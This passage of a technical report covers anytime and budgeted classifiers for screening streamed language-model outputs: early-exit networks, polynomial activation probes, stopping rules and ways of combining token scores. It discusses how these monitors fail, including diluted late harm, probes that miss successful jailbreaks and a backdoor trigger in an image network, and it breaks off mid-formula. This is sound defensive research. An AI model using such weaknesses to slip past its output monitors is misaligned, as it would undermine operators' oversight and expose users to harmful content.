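# Anytime and budgeted classification for real-time screening of AI outputs

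## What an anytime classifier is and why output screening needs one

An anytime classifier sorts items into classes and returns a usable answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answers are meant to improve the longer it runs. Budgeted classification is the related problem of classifying many items under a limit on total computation, where the program may use more computation on some items than on others. Both ideas are older than language models. They matter for screening AI outputs because a language model produces text piece by piece, and whoever screens it often has to act before the text or its analysis is complete.

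### Screening text that is still arriving

A language model produces text one token at a time, each about the size of a short word or part of one. A provider can wait for the last token and send the whole answer, or it can stream, passing tokens on as they appear so that the user sees the start of the answer sooner. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, a documentation page for its screening software, reports timings for 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token reached the user after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, and the longest wait without it was 7.4 seconds. Streaming clearly shortens the wait, but 20 requests timed with what NVIDIA calls a very basic script are weak evidence for the exact ratio.

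Streaming delivers an output piece by piece, before there is a complete text to check. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Streaming API responses* that partial completions may be harder to evaluate, and adds that the moderation scores a developer can request along with an answer arrive only once the full output exists. Elsewhere in its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to review those scores before they show the output to a user or take "downstream actions". Such actions matter because the output often goes to another program, which may send an email or run a command as soon as it has the text. A developer who relies on these scores and strictly follows the advice can't stream outputs.

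Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the interval between display and verdict an exposure window. Software vendors mostly let the customer choose its length. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's Bedrock service. The default holds back one or more chunks of text until a scan of them finishes, which adds some delay, and the alternative is asynchronous. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the manual for a separate screening library, describes a similar choice: the default waits for every check, and the faster setting checks only the user's input before showing text. Holding back chunks shortens the exposure, but the third chunk is still scanned without the fourth. Anyone who shows text before the full output has been screened relies on a partial verdict, which comes from a classifier that has not finished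 computing or has not yet received the whole output.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A screening classifier takes a text, usually with the prompt that led to it, and returns a numerical score. In this report, a higher score always means that the text is more likely to be harmful. The running score s_t is the score after t tokens or t steps of computation. The classifier flags the output when s_t ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold.

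Suppose a provider screens 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. More than half of the 189 flags fall on harmless outputs because harmless outputs are much more common. Lowering θ can only add flags, so recall and the false alarm rate each rise or stay the same.

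A monitor that scores every token can raise a false alarm at any of them, so its false alarm rate has to count a harmless output as flagged if the score crosses the threshold even once. If each token of a harmless 500-token answer had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of such answers would be flagged. Neighbouring tokens get similar scores, so the real figure should be lower, but the risk still grows with length. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) therefore let the operator choose a number k, and the monitor ends the output only after k of its tokens have scored as harmful.

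A flag has no effect until someone assigns a response to it. The operator can release the text anyway, hold it while the analysis continues, stop the generation, or escalate the case to a stronger classifier or a person. The consequences of a mistake depend on which response the operator chooses.

### Two clocks

A classifier's verdict can be partial for two unrelated reasons, and conflating them causes much of the confusion in this subject. The text may be fixed while the classifier still has computing to do, or the classifier may do the same small amount of work on each token while more tokens are still to come. It helps to think of two clocks, a computation clock that measures how much computing the classifier has done and a text clock that measures how much of the text has arrived.

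*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that can stop after different amounts of computation. It is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations (long lists of numbers) that the monitored model has already computed. The probe averages the activations over all tokens into one list and starts with a weighted sum of its entries. It then adds a correction based on products of pairs of entries, then one based on products of three, and so on up to a chosen limit. Each correction refines the existing score, so the operator can stop after any of them and have a verdict. The operator can fix the number of corrections in advance to fit a computation budget, or let the program stop as soon as the estimated probability of harm is clearly high or clearly low. The experiments used complete prompts, so the amount of text did not change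 while the probe ran.

Li and colleagues' monitor gives each new token a harm score as the model emits it, based on the prompt and all the preceding text. They report a macro F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, of over 0.95 after an average of the first 18% of the tokens. This is comparable to the scores of classifiers that read the full text. The prompt probably accounts for some of this early accuracy. In their dataset, about two thirds of the responses to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with fewer than 2% of the responses to other prompts, so the prompt provides a good deal of information before the response begins.

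One output can illustrate both clocks. A company asks a model for course material on email fraud, and the model begins with a sample fraudulent email. The table gives invented scores from a quick check and a slower, more thorough one.

| Output so far | Quick check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|
| "Example one." | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Example one. Your account is locked. Enter your password at the link below." | 0.85 | 0.60 |
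| The same, then: "This message is a fake. Here is how to spot it." | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The computation clock advances along each row, and the text clock advances down each column. In the second row, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.60 as the classifier takes more of the request into account, while the words stay the same. With θ at 0.7, the quick check flags this harmless output at the second row, but the thorough check never flags it.

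The uncertainty that remains along a row comes entirely from the classifier, so more computation or a better classifier can reduce it. Down a column, part of the uncertainty is about words that have not been written yet. The text in the second row could equally have continued with instructions for sending the message to a list of pensioners, and no analysis of that row alone could rule this out.

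A classifier can be designed to estimate either whether the text so far is harmful or whether the continuation is likely to be. Both estimates can be correct even when they differ. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", where a prefix is the part of an output that the model has generated so far. These words don't yet contain an instruction, so a classifier that looks for harm in the existing text may pass them, but one trained to forecast the likely continuation should give them a high score.

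Waiting for more computation uses hardware time and, if the provider is holding the text back, delays the reader. Waiting for more text leaves the reader exposed to any harmful content in the part already shown. If an output is stopped at the second row, the operator cannot see how it would have continued, and so cannot learn from it whether stopping was right.

The simplest way to screen a stream is to rerun a classifier meant for complete texts on every new prefix, so the computation per token grows as the text gets longer. For a 500-token answer, the classifier reads 125,250 tokens in all, while a monitor that keeps its intermediate results reads 500. Li and colleagues object to this waste in existing tools. Their more serious objection is that such a classifier tends to recognise harm late because it was trained only on complete texts.

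### The origin of the idea in planning research

The word "anytime" comes from work on robots and medical software in the late 1980s. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) begins with a classification problem much like output screening. A robot stands beside a conveyor belt, and a partition hides part of the belt. Someone behind the partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, sometimes singly and sometimes in a rush. The robot has to classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right.

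For such problems Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms. The machine can suspend and resume these algorithms with negligible overhead, they return some answer whenever the machine terminates them, and their answers improve with time in some well-behaved way. A performance profile describes this improvement by plotting the quality of the answer against the time spent on it. An ordinary algorithm has a one-shot profile, because its answer has no value until it finishes, when it has its full value. Other profiles rise steadily, or rise fast and level off. A moderation service that returns its scores only at the end of an output has a one-shot profile on the text clock.

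Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), a paper that dates from 1987 and went online much later, had asked when such a process ought to stop. His example is a patient in intensive care with rapidly changing breathing symptoms. A program estimates the probability of a certain condition, on which a costly treatment depends, and the estimate becomes more precise with time. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate at time t by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as the patient waits:

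value of answering at t = value of the estimate at t × discount for delay at t

The product rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should answer at the peak even though more computation would still sharpen the estimate. If the patient gets worse, the discount becomes steeper, and a cruder method that improves quickly at the start can become more useful than one that is more precise in the long run. Horvitz sketched these curves as illustrations and did not measure them, but in general the best time to stop depends on both the performance profile and how quickly delay reduces the answer's value.

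*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) sets out the standard distinction between two kinds of algorithm that trade time for quality. An interruptible algorithm can give an answer whenever it is asked for one. A contract algorithm needs to know its running time in advance so it can plan its work to fit, and it may have no answer if it is interrupted early. Contract algorithms are often easier to design, and a general method, which the paper credits to Russell and Zilberstein, can make them interruptible. The method runs the contract algorithm with contracts of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and on interruption returns the answer from the longest completed run.

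The worst moment to interrupt this recipe is just before a run ends. After almost 15 units of time (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), the last finished run is the one of length 4, so the user has waited nearly four times as long as that run took. The ratio approaches four as the runs grow. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in 1999 that no other sequence on a single processor has a lower worst-case ratio. Bernstein and colleagues found that the best ratio for m processors is (m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and falls towards one as m grows. The bound assumes that each run starts from scratch. Early-exit networks are attractive because they can avoid the bound by keeping their earlier work and giving intermediate verdicts during a single computation.

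A second assumption, which Bernstein and colleagues make, is that quality never falls as time passes. This fits classification less well. A program looking for a short route can guarantee that its answer never gets worse by measuring each route it finds and keeping the shortest. A classifier can't check its verdicts against the truth, because nobody has labelled the case in front of it. Its performance profile can rise on average over many cases while some verdicts change from right to wrong, as they do between the first and second rows of the quick check.

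### Two settings from image recognition

Thirty years after the conveyor belt, the same ideas entered deep learning through image recognition, and the vocabulary from that work is still used. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) separated two settings.

In anytime prediction, each image x has a computing budget B that is unknown beforehand. An outside event interrupts the classifier, which must then output its current answer. Huang and colleagues treat x and B as draws from a joint distribution and look for the classifier f with the smallest expected loss, E[L(f(x), B)], where L measures how bad the answer available within B is. A classifier whose answers are useless at five milliseconds has a high expected loss if interruptions often come then, even if its answers are excellent at ten.

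In budgeted batch classification, the total computing budget B for a set of M images is known in advance. The classifier can do better than an equal split by using less than B/M on easy images and more on hard ones. Huang and colleagues had search engines and social media companies in mind, and calculated that an extra tenth of a second per image, over a trillion images, adds up to about 3,170 years of processor time. The most familiar way to split such a budget unevenly is a cascade, in which a fast classifier runs on every case and a slower one runs only on the doubtful ones.

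Output screening belongs to both settings. Its deadline arrives when the next chunk is due on the user's screen or when a tool is about to execute a command, and the processors that check one conversation are also checking thousands of others. It differs from both settings because the output is still being generated while it is screened. A photograph is complete before its classification starts, and so is an object that has cleared the partition on Dean and Boddy's belt. Because no new input arrives during classification in those problems, their methods can determine how much longer to examine a prefix but not how much more of the output to let through.

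## Classifiers that improve their verdict with more computation

A classifier that judges a fixed text has all its evidence from the start, so only computation takes time. Its designer has to order the computation so that the first part gives a usable verdict and the rest improves it. One way is to add terms to a sum, and another is to put several exits into a neural network.

### From boosting to early exits

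Boosting, a technique that predates deep learning, builds a score out of many simple rules:

f(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + α₃h₃(x) + …

Each h is a rule, such as whether the text contains the word "password", and each α is that rule's weight. Training adds one rule at a time, choosing the one that best corrects the errors of the sum so far. Any partial sum is itself a score, so the operator can stop after any term. But ordinary boosting ignores how long a rule takes to compute, so it may well put a slow one first.

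In *SpeedBoost*, Grubb and Bagnell (2012) also made the choice depend on how much computation each rule requires. Training weighs that computation against how much the rule lowers the loss, as *SpeedMachines* (2013), a later paper on the same method, explains. A rule that helps a little but needs little computation can therefore come before one that helps more but needs much more. Grubb and Bagnell proved that variants of their algorithm compete with any other sequence of the same rules that uses the same total computation. The proof concerns the loss over a whole dataset, so the score of a single text can still get worse as terms are added.

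A deep neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers and normally gives a verdict only after the last. An early-exit network also has small classifiers attached to intermediate layers that can give a verdict earlier. BranchyNet, which Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung published in 2016, used such exits to make image recognition faster.

Adding an early exit to a network can make its final classifier less accurate. When Huang and colleagues added a single intermediate classifier to a ResNet, a standard image network, the final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, with larger drops for earlier exits. They suspected that training had optimized the early layers for the nearby exit and discarded information that later layers needed. The early exits were also inaccurate, because the first layers of an image network detect fine detail but capture little of the image's overall structure.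 Their Multi-Scale Dense Network therefore computes both coarse and fine features at every depth. It also connects each layer to all later ones, so that later layers can recover information an intermediate layer has discarded.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, tried two other solutions. The first was to freeze a trained network and train only the exits. This leaves the final verdict unchanged, but the exits are weaker because the network's layers weren't trained to support them. The second was to train the network and exits together, giving the exits almost no weight in the loss at first and more later. This often made the final classifier better than the original, so the damage that Huang and colleagues measured isn't inevitable.

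### Adding terms to a linear probe

The polynomial probe of Oldfield and colleagues, which they published at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies the boosting idea to the averaged activations of a language model. Write z for the list of D averages at one layer. The first term is a linear probe, the most common kind of activation probe:

s₁ = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability of harm. A linear probe gives each activation the same weight regardless of the others' values, so it can't capture cases where one activation indicates harm only when another is also high. The pair term captures this dependence, and higher-degree terms do the same for larger groups.

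Written out in full, these terms are enormous. Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, has 5,376 activations at each layer, so the pairs alone would need about 29 million weights and the triples about 155 billion. Oldfield and colleagues use a compressed form in which the term of degree k is

λ₁(u₁·z)^k + λ₂(u₂·z)^k + … + λ_R(u_R·z)^k

Here u₁·z is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe. The classifier computes R such sums, raises each to the power k, and adds the results with weights λ. Multiplying out the powers gives products of k activations, so every such interaction is still included, but their weights can no longer vary independently. With a rank R of 64, each term needs about 344,000 weights, regardless of degree. The form is symmetric, so it has a single weight for the product z₁z₂z₃, where the full table would have six, one for each order of the factors.

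The formula also shows exactly how much each pair of activations contributed to a verdict. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the score after two terms was 18.11, while the strongest pairs that Oldfield and colleagues list contributed about 0.005 each. An attribution spread over so many small contributions is exact, but it hardly explains the verdict to a person. Oldfield and colleagues concede that the combinations aren't obviously legible.

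Training proceeds one degree at a time. The first step fits an ordinary linear probe and freezes it. The second fits the weights of the pair term so that s₂, the sum of both terms, predicts the labels as well as possible, then freezes those weights. This avoids the conflict between early and late exits, because training a later term can't change an earlier one. The verdict after one term is the same as the linear probe's, and a developer can later add a sixth term without changing the first five. When Oldfield and colleagues trained the polynomial only for its final score, the truncated versions weren't reliable classifiers.

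To let the number of terms depend on the prompt, the operator chooses a number τ between 0 and 0.5. After each term, the classifier computes the probability σ(s) and stops if it lies outside the interval (τ, 1 − τ). If the probability never leaves the interval, the classifier returns the score of the full polynomial. With τ at 0.5, the classifier stops after the linear probe for every prompt, and as τ approaches zero, it computes all the terms for nearly every prompt.

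### An example with two activations

Suppose that z₁ is high when a prompt mentions poisons and z₂ is high when it asks for instructions. Real activations rarely have such tidy meanings. The linear probe and the pair term are

s₁ = −3 + z₁ + z₂

s₂ = s₁ + ½(z₁ + z₂)² − ½(z₁ − z₂)²

The pair term has rank 2 and multiplies out to 2z₁z₂, so it is large only when both activations are high. With τ = 0.1, the classifier stops when its probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

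| Prompt | z₁ | z₂ | s₁ | Probability after one term | s₂ | Probability after two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to fold a paper boat | 0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.08 | not computed | not computed |
| How to poison a neighbour | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| The history of arsenic | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The paper boat prompt is a clear case, so the classifier stops after the first term. The linear probe gives the other two prompts the same score, so no threshold could separate them. The pair term adds 3 to the second prompt's score and nothing to the third's. The classification of the third prompt remains uncertain, at 0.38, because the polynomial has no terms left. A threshold of 0.5 would let this prompt pass, while a more cautious system could send it to a stronger classifier.

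The exit rule relies on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 8% of the prompts assigned a probability of 0.08 should be harmful. If the first term is overconfident, harmful prompts exit before the later terms are computed. Oldfield and colleagues found their probes reasonably well calibrated at every exit. The section on stopping rules covers how to set such a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

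### Results on WildGuardMix

The main experiment used WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 86,800 training and 1,700 test items labelled harmful or harmless, including many prompts designed to evade safety measures. Oldfield and colleagues trained polynomials of degree 5 and rank 64 on the activations of four language models. They tried two layers per model, kept the one that did better on validation prompts, and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds. The scores below are F1 on the test set, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that fall on harmful prompts. The bilinear probe, included for comparison, is a simpler classifier that uses products of pairs of activations.

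| Monitored model | Linear probe | Bilinear probe | Full polynomial | Gain over linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

These gains are small. On Gemma, the bilinear probe gets nearly all of the improvement with about a quarter of the weights, and on Llama it beats the polynomial. The polynomial raised Qwen's validation score from 95.77 to 97.62, but almost none of that gain carried over to the test set. All four polynomials scored between 9 and 13 points lower on the test set than on validation, so changing the prompts affected scores far more than adding four terms.

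The paper's introduction reports up to 10% better accuracy than linear probes. That figure comes from prompts about individuals' private information and prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, at layer 40 of Gemma. Over the whole test set, F1 at that layer rose from 86.86 to 88.50. Higher-order terms may help with those two kinds of harm, but each category is a small sample in a test set of 1,700 items, and comparing many categories will turn up a few large differences by chance.

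Results on ToxicChat, a dataset the probes weren't trained on, are better evidence that the extra terms help. It contains 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them labelled toxic. Compared with the linear probe, the Gemma polynomial cut the false alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.0% and raised recall from 78.7% to 82.2%. On a third dataset, from OpenAI, the false alarm rate fell only from 32.6% to 32.0%. Oldfield and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to differing definitions of harm. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels as non-toxic.

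All of these results are for recognising harmful requests in prompts or other complete texts. An operator could apply the same formula to activations averaged over a response, but the scores may not carry over. Oldfield and colleagues also trained on the BeaverTails dataset, which labels question-answer pairs, but they used those labels only as a noisy substitute for labels on the prompt.

With medium to high values of τ, the cascade of terms often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe. (A later section examines the use of weight counts as a proxy for computation.) But exiting early saved little computation relative to running the model. The full polynomial takes about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, whereas Gemma needs roughly 27 billion to process a single token. Anyone already running the model can therefore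 evaluate all five terms on every prompt with little extra computation. Per-case exits make much more sense when the later stages need a lot of computation.

### Why more computation can worsen a verdict

Oldfield and colleagues report that neither their polynomials nor the neural-network probes they compared them with improved steadily with more computation. Training could set a useless term to zero, but it only minimizes the average loss on the training prompts, and a term that lowers that average may still raise the loss on other prompts. High powers probably add to the problem, because if u·z doubles, a fifth-degree term grows 32-fold. A prompt with unusual activations can therefore get a huge correction from a term fitted to ordinary ones. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

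In deep networks, Kaya and colleagues call the problem overthinking, which occurs when an earlier exit already has the right answer. The rest of the computation is wasted, and it is harmful if the final answer is wrong. To measure this, they added six exits to a network that sorts images into 200 classes, at points between 15% and 90% of its total computation. The final classifier was right on 59% of the images, but at least one of the six exits and the final classifier was right on 75%. An earlier exit was therefore right on roughly two in five of the images that the final classifier got wrong. In other networks, this share reached about half.

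The first exit correctly classified a picture of a banana with a peeled top based on its overall shape, but the final classifier responded to the exposed tip and labeled it "ice cream". Something similar could happen with text if a later layer gives weight to a detail that an earlier layer ignored, such as a reassuring phrase in a harmful request.

These figures need careful interpretation when the classifier only decides whether an output is harmful or harmless. With two possible answers, if the verdict changes between layers and the final one is wrong, an earlier one must have been right, so the case counts as overthinking. The count leaves out cases in which later layers corrected an early mistake. An operator needs both numbers to decide whether to trust the early exit.

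Stopping at the first confident exit works well for avoiding unnecessary computation. Kaya and colleagues cut average computation by more than half on two of their three image datasets without losing accuracy. The method is less effective at preventing the final classifier from replacing a correct early verdict with a wrong one. In those cases, the early exit's confidence averaged only about 0.3, against 0.6 for other correct verdicts, so many of these images continued to the final classifier.

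Disagreement between exits was a better warning sign of error than low confidence. Kaya and colleagues added up the distances between the final probabilities and those at each exit, and called the sum "confusion". Only 5.5% of the network's errors had less confusion than an average correct verdict, while 24% had more confidence than an average correct verdict. For screening, this suggests escalating an output when the exits disagree, even if the last one gives a high confidence score.

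Early exits also helped against sabotage when Kaya and colleagues tested them on one attack on one network. An attacker had trained the network to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a picture. The final classifier labeled 12% of such pictures correctly, compared with 87% for the fourth exit and 84% for the network as a whole with confidence-based exits. An attacker who knew about the exits could presumably train the trigger to work at earlier exits.

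### Keeping the verdict from getting worse

In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways a classifier can improve with computation time. Marginal monotonicity means its average quality over many cases never falls from one exit to the next. Conditional monotonicity means quality never falls for any single case. Conditional monotonicity implies marginal monotonicity, but not the reverse.

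The Multi-Scale Dense Network improves with more computation on average, but not on every input. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, its average accuracy rose at every exit. But for about a quarter of the pictures, the probability it assigned to the true class fell by at least 50 percentage points at some point, and for about 30% it gave the right answer at one exit and a wrong one later. For one picture, the probability was about 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last, so the answer would depend largely on when the network was interrupted.

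The simplest remedy is to cache the most confident verdict so far and return that one instead of the latest. Jazbec and colleagues prefer to multiply the outputs of all the exits up to the current one. In the strict form of this method, each exit either keeps or removes each class, and a removed class never comes back. If there are four classes and the first exit keeps three, each of those gets a probability of 1/3. If the second exit keeps two of those, each gets 1/2, and if the third keeps one, it gets 1. The probability of a class that survives to the end therefore never falls. This guarantee is useless if an exit removes the true class.

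The strict form also lowers accuracy, because it has to choose at random among the surviving classes. The practical version uses the scores themselves:

p_m(y) ∝ max(f₁(y), 0)^(w₁) × max(f₂(y), 0)^(w₂) × … × max(f_m(y), 0)^(w_m)

Here f_i(y) is the raw score that exit i gives to class y, and the weights w grow with depth because later exits are usually better. A negative score still eliminates a class, but positive scores now rank the remaining classes. However, the strict guarantee no longer holds, and small drops can occur. The method takes about three lines of code and requires no retraining.

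On CIFAR-100, it reduced the share of pictures that the network got right at one exit but wrong at a later one from about 30% to 13%, with no loss of average accuracy. Part of this reduction came from the network getting more pictures wrong at every exit. The share of such pictures rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, or to 18.6% with caching.

The other drawback is poor calibration. Many classes have not yet been ruled out at the first exits, so the product gives each of them too low a probability. Jazbec and colleagues consider this tolerable in the anytime setting, where an outside event stops the computation regardless of the classifier's confidence. But a screening system with an exit rule such as τ uses that confidence to decide when to stop, so an underconfident early exit would pass nearly every output on to the later stages and eliminate the savings in computation. Training the network in the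 ordinary way first and switching to the product for the last third of training fixes the calibration in most cases, but sacrifices some accuracy and monotonicity.

The remedy is also weakest when there are few classes, which is the case where output screening would need it. Jazbec and colleagues recommend caching instead when there are fewer than five. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews with two classes, the product brought no consistent improvement. But caching also has a weakness with two classes. If an early exit confidently misclassifies a harmful text, its verdict can override a later one that is correct but less confident.

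### Exits in language models that act as classifiers

Early exits save far more computation in an external classifier, which may have billions of weights, than in a probe. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes an external classifier called TACIT that judges trajectories, the records of an AI agent's actions and tool use. It feeds each trajectory to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, and applies a probe to the model's activations. Macro F1 for probes at different depths rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. The classifier can therefore stop at layer 22 and skip more than a third of the network, and a developer can delete the later layers.

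Despite the slip at the end, the later layers may still hold the information about harm, but in a form that is harder for a simple probe to read. *Agent Safety From Within* suggests that intermediate layers represent meaning, while the last ones turn it back into a form suited to producing the next token. Consistent with this, a stronger version of the classifier that combines several layers did slightly better at full depth, with 86.2 against 85.3 at layer 22.

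TACIT uses the same exit for every trajectory, so an easy case takes as much computation as a hard one. Letting easy cases exit earlier would save more, but only if the early layers' confidence reliably indicates when they are right. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its setting, language models answer questions using text from the user, some of it misleading. Its method bars exits in the first half of the layers because early layers were often overconfident in wrong answers. This rule worked across all the tasks and models in the paper, though according to the paper the best cutoff may differ in other settings. In a 36-layer classifier, the rule would require even the easiest output to pass through 18 layers.

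## Cheap scores that update with every token

A classifier that exits halfway through its layers still runs half of a second language model on every output. An activation probe needs no second model, and a linear probe adds only a weighted sum to the monitored model's computation for each token.

### One weighted sum per token

Oldfield and colleagues scored one average per prompt, but a monitor for streamed text scores each token as it arrives. If x_t is the list of activations at token t, a linear probe with weights w and a constant b computes

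a_t = b + w · x_t

As before, σ turns this score into a probability of harm. The running score s_t then combines the token scores a₁ to a_t.

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at each token depend on that token and the text before it, but not on the text after it. The word "mix" can therefore get a low score in a bread recipe and a high one in bomb-making instructions. Later tokens never change earlier activations, so the monitor never has to recompute an old score.

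Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, calculate the cost of a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B. They give the model 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Each activation takes one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

An external classifier takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a small one with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe. The dimensions in this calculation look doubtful. Oldfield and colleagues put the model's width at 5,376, which would raise the probe's figure to about 495,000 even with 46 layers. The external classifier would still need about 16,000 times as many operations, so the conclusion holds. The probe's figure leaves out the work of collecting activations from every layer while the model runs.

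Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained an all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of user conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than their extra-small external classifier and nearly as many as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and more when it read fewer layers. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did. Because the attacks were recordings, nobody in this test was trying to fool the probe.

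*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines what such probes detect by comparing them with the refusals of 15 language models. A probe on a formatting token after the prompt caught 7.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did at the same false alarm rate. The paper attributes this gain to the probe detecting the model's own decision to refuse more precisely, not to a separate judgment of harm. Such a probe is weakest when an operator most needs it, because a jailbreak works by getting the model not to refuse. Among the harmful prompts that the models answered, these probes caught only 15–20%, about the same as the 19% for Llama Guard 3, an external classifier. A probe on the response may do better because it has access to the harmful text itself.

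An external classifier can also score every token without rereading the text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a model with 0.8 billion weights that reads the prompt and response and scores each token with a weighted sum of its own final activations. The previous version wrote out a verdict in words, which would be far too slow to repeat at every token. The new version needs about 1.6 billion operations per token (two per weight), more than 4,000 times as many as the all-layer probe. But a company can use it without access to the monitored model's activations.

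### From token scores to a running score

Single-token scores are noisy, so the monitor has to combine them, and the method matters a lot. In the invented example below, token 3 has a stray high score and tokens 7 to 9 form a harmful passage. The scores are probabilities, the threshold is 0.7, and the moving average starts at zero and gives half its weight to the newest token.

| Token | Token score | Mean so far | Moving average | Mean of last three | Highest mean of three so far |
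|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

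**Mean.** The simplest running score is

s_t = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_t) / t

In the example, the mean never gets above 0.43 because the harmless tokens dilute the harmful passage. If the passage's three tokens had come first, the mean would have been 0.80 at token 1 and the monitor would have stopped the output there. The mean is therefore least reliable for harm that comes late in a long text.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) show in *Speculative Probing* that the dilution can be severe. They inserted personal data into half of a set of documents, cut all the documents to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes to detect which ones contained the data. A small neural network that read averaged activations classified 72% of the 100 test documents correctly. A probe that took maxima over the tokens classified all of them correctly, but it also read a different layer, which may account for part of the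 gap.

**Exponential moving average.** This method gives the newest token a fixed weight α and lets older tokens fade:

s_t = α a_t + (1 − α) s_{t−1}

With α at 0.5, the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. In the example, the score crosses the threshold at token 9 and immediately falls back below it. Stopping at the first crossing would catch the passage, but checking only the final score would miss it.

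*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared the two methods on prompts about biological weapons. The probes had the same training and differed only in how they combined the scores at test time. The mean probe did worse than the smallest external classifier in the study, which used 0.6% as much computation as the monitored model. The probe that took the highest value of the moving average did better than a classifier that used 2% as much.

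A moving average is weak because its memory is short. With α at 0.5, two stray scores of 0.9 after a run of harmless tokens at 0.1 raise the average to the threshold of 0.7. A smaller α protects better against stray scores but delays detection. With α at 0.1, the average crosses the threshold only after 14 consecutive tokens at 0.9.

**Attention weighting.** An attention probe learns which tokens to take into account. It computes two numbers for each token, an importance q and a value v, and averages the values using weights that grow exponentially with importance:

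s_t = (e^{q₁}v₁ + … + e^{q_t}v_t) / (e^{q₁} + … + e^{q_t})

Probes usually add up several such averages, called heads. Attention delays the dilution of harmful tokens as a text grows, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have an importance 5 higher than the rest, so that each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The harmful tokens get 60% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.2% in a text of 900,000.

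**Hard maximum.** MultiMax, a probe design from Google, replaces each head's average with its highest score over all tokens. If m_h(j) is the score of head h at token j, then

s_t = max m₁(j) + max m₂(j) + … + max m_H(j)

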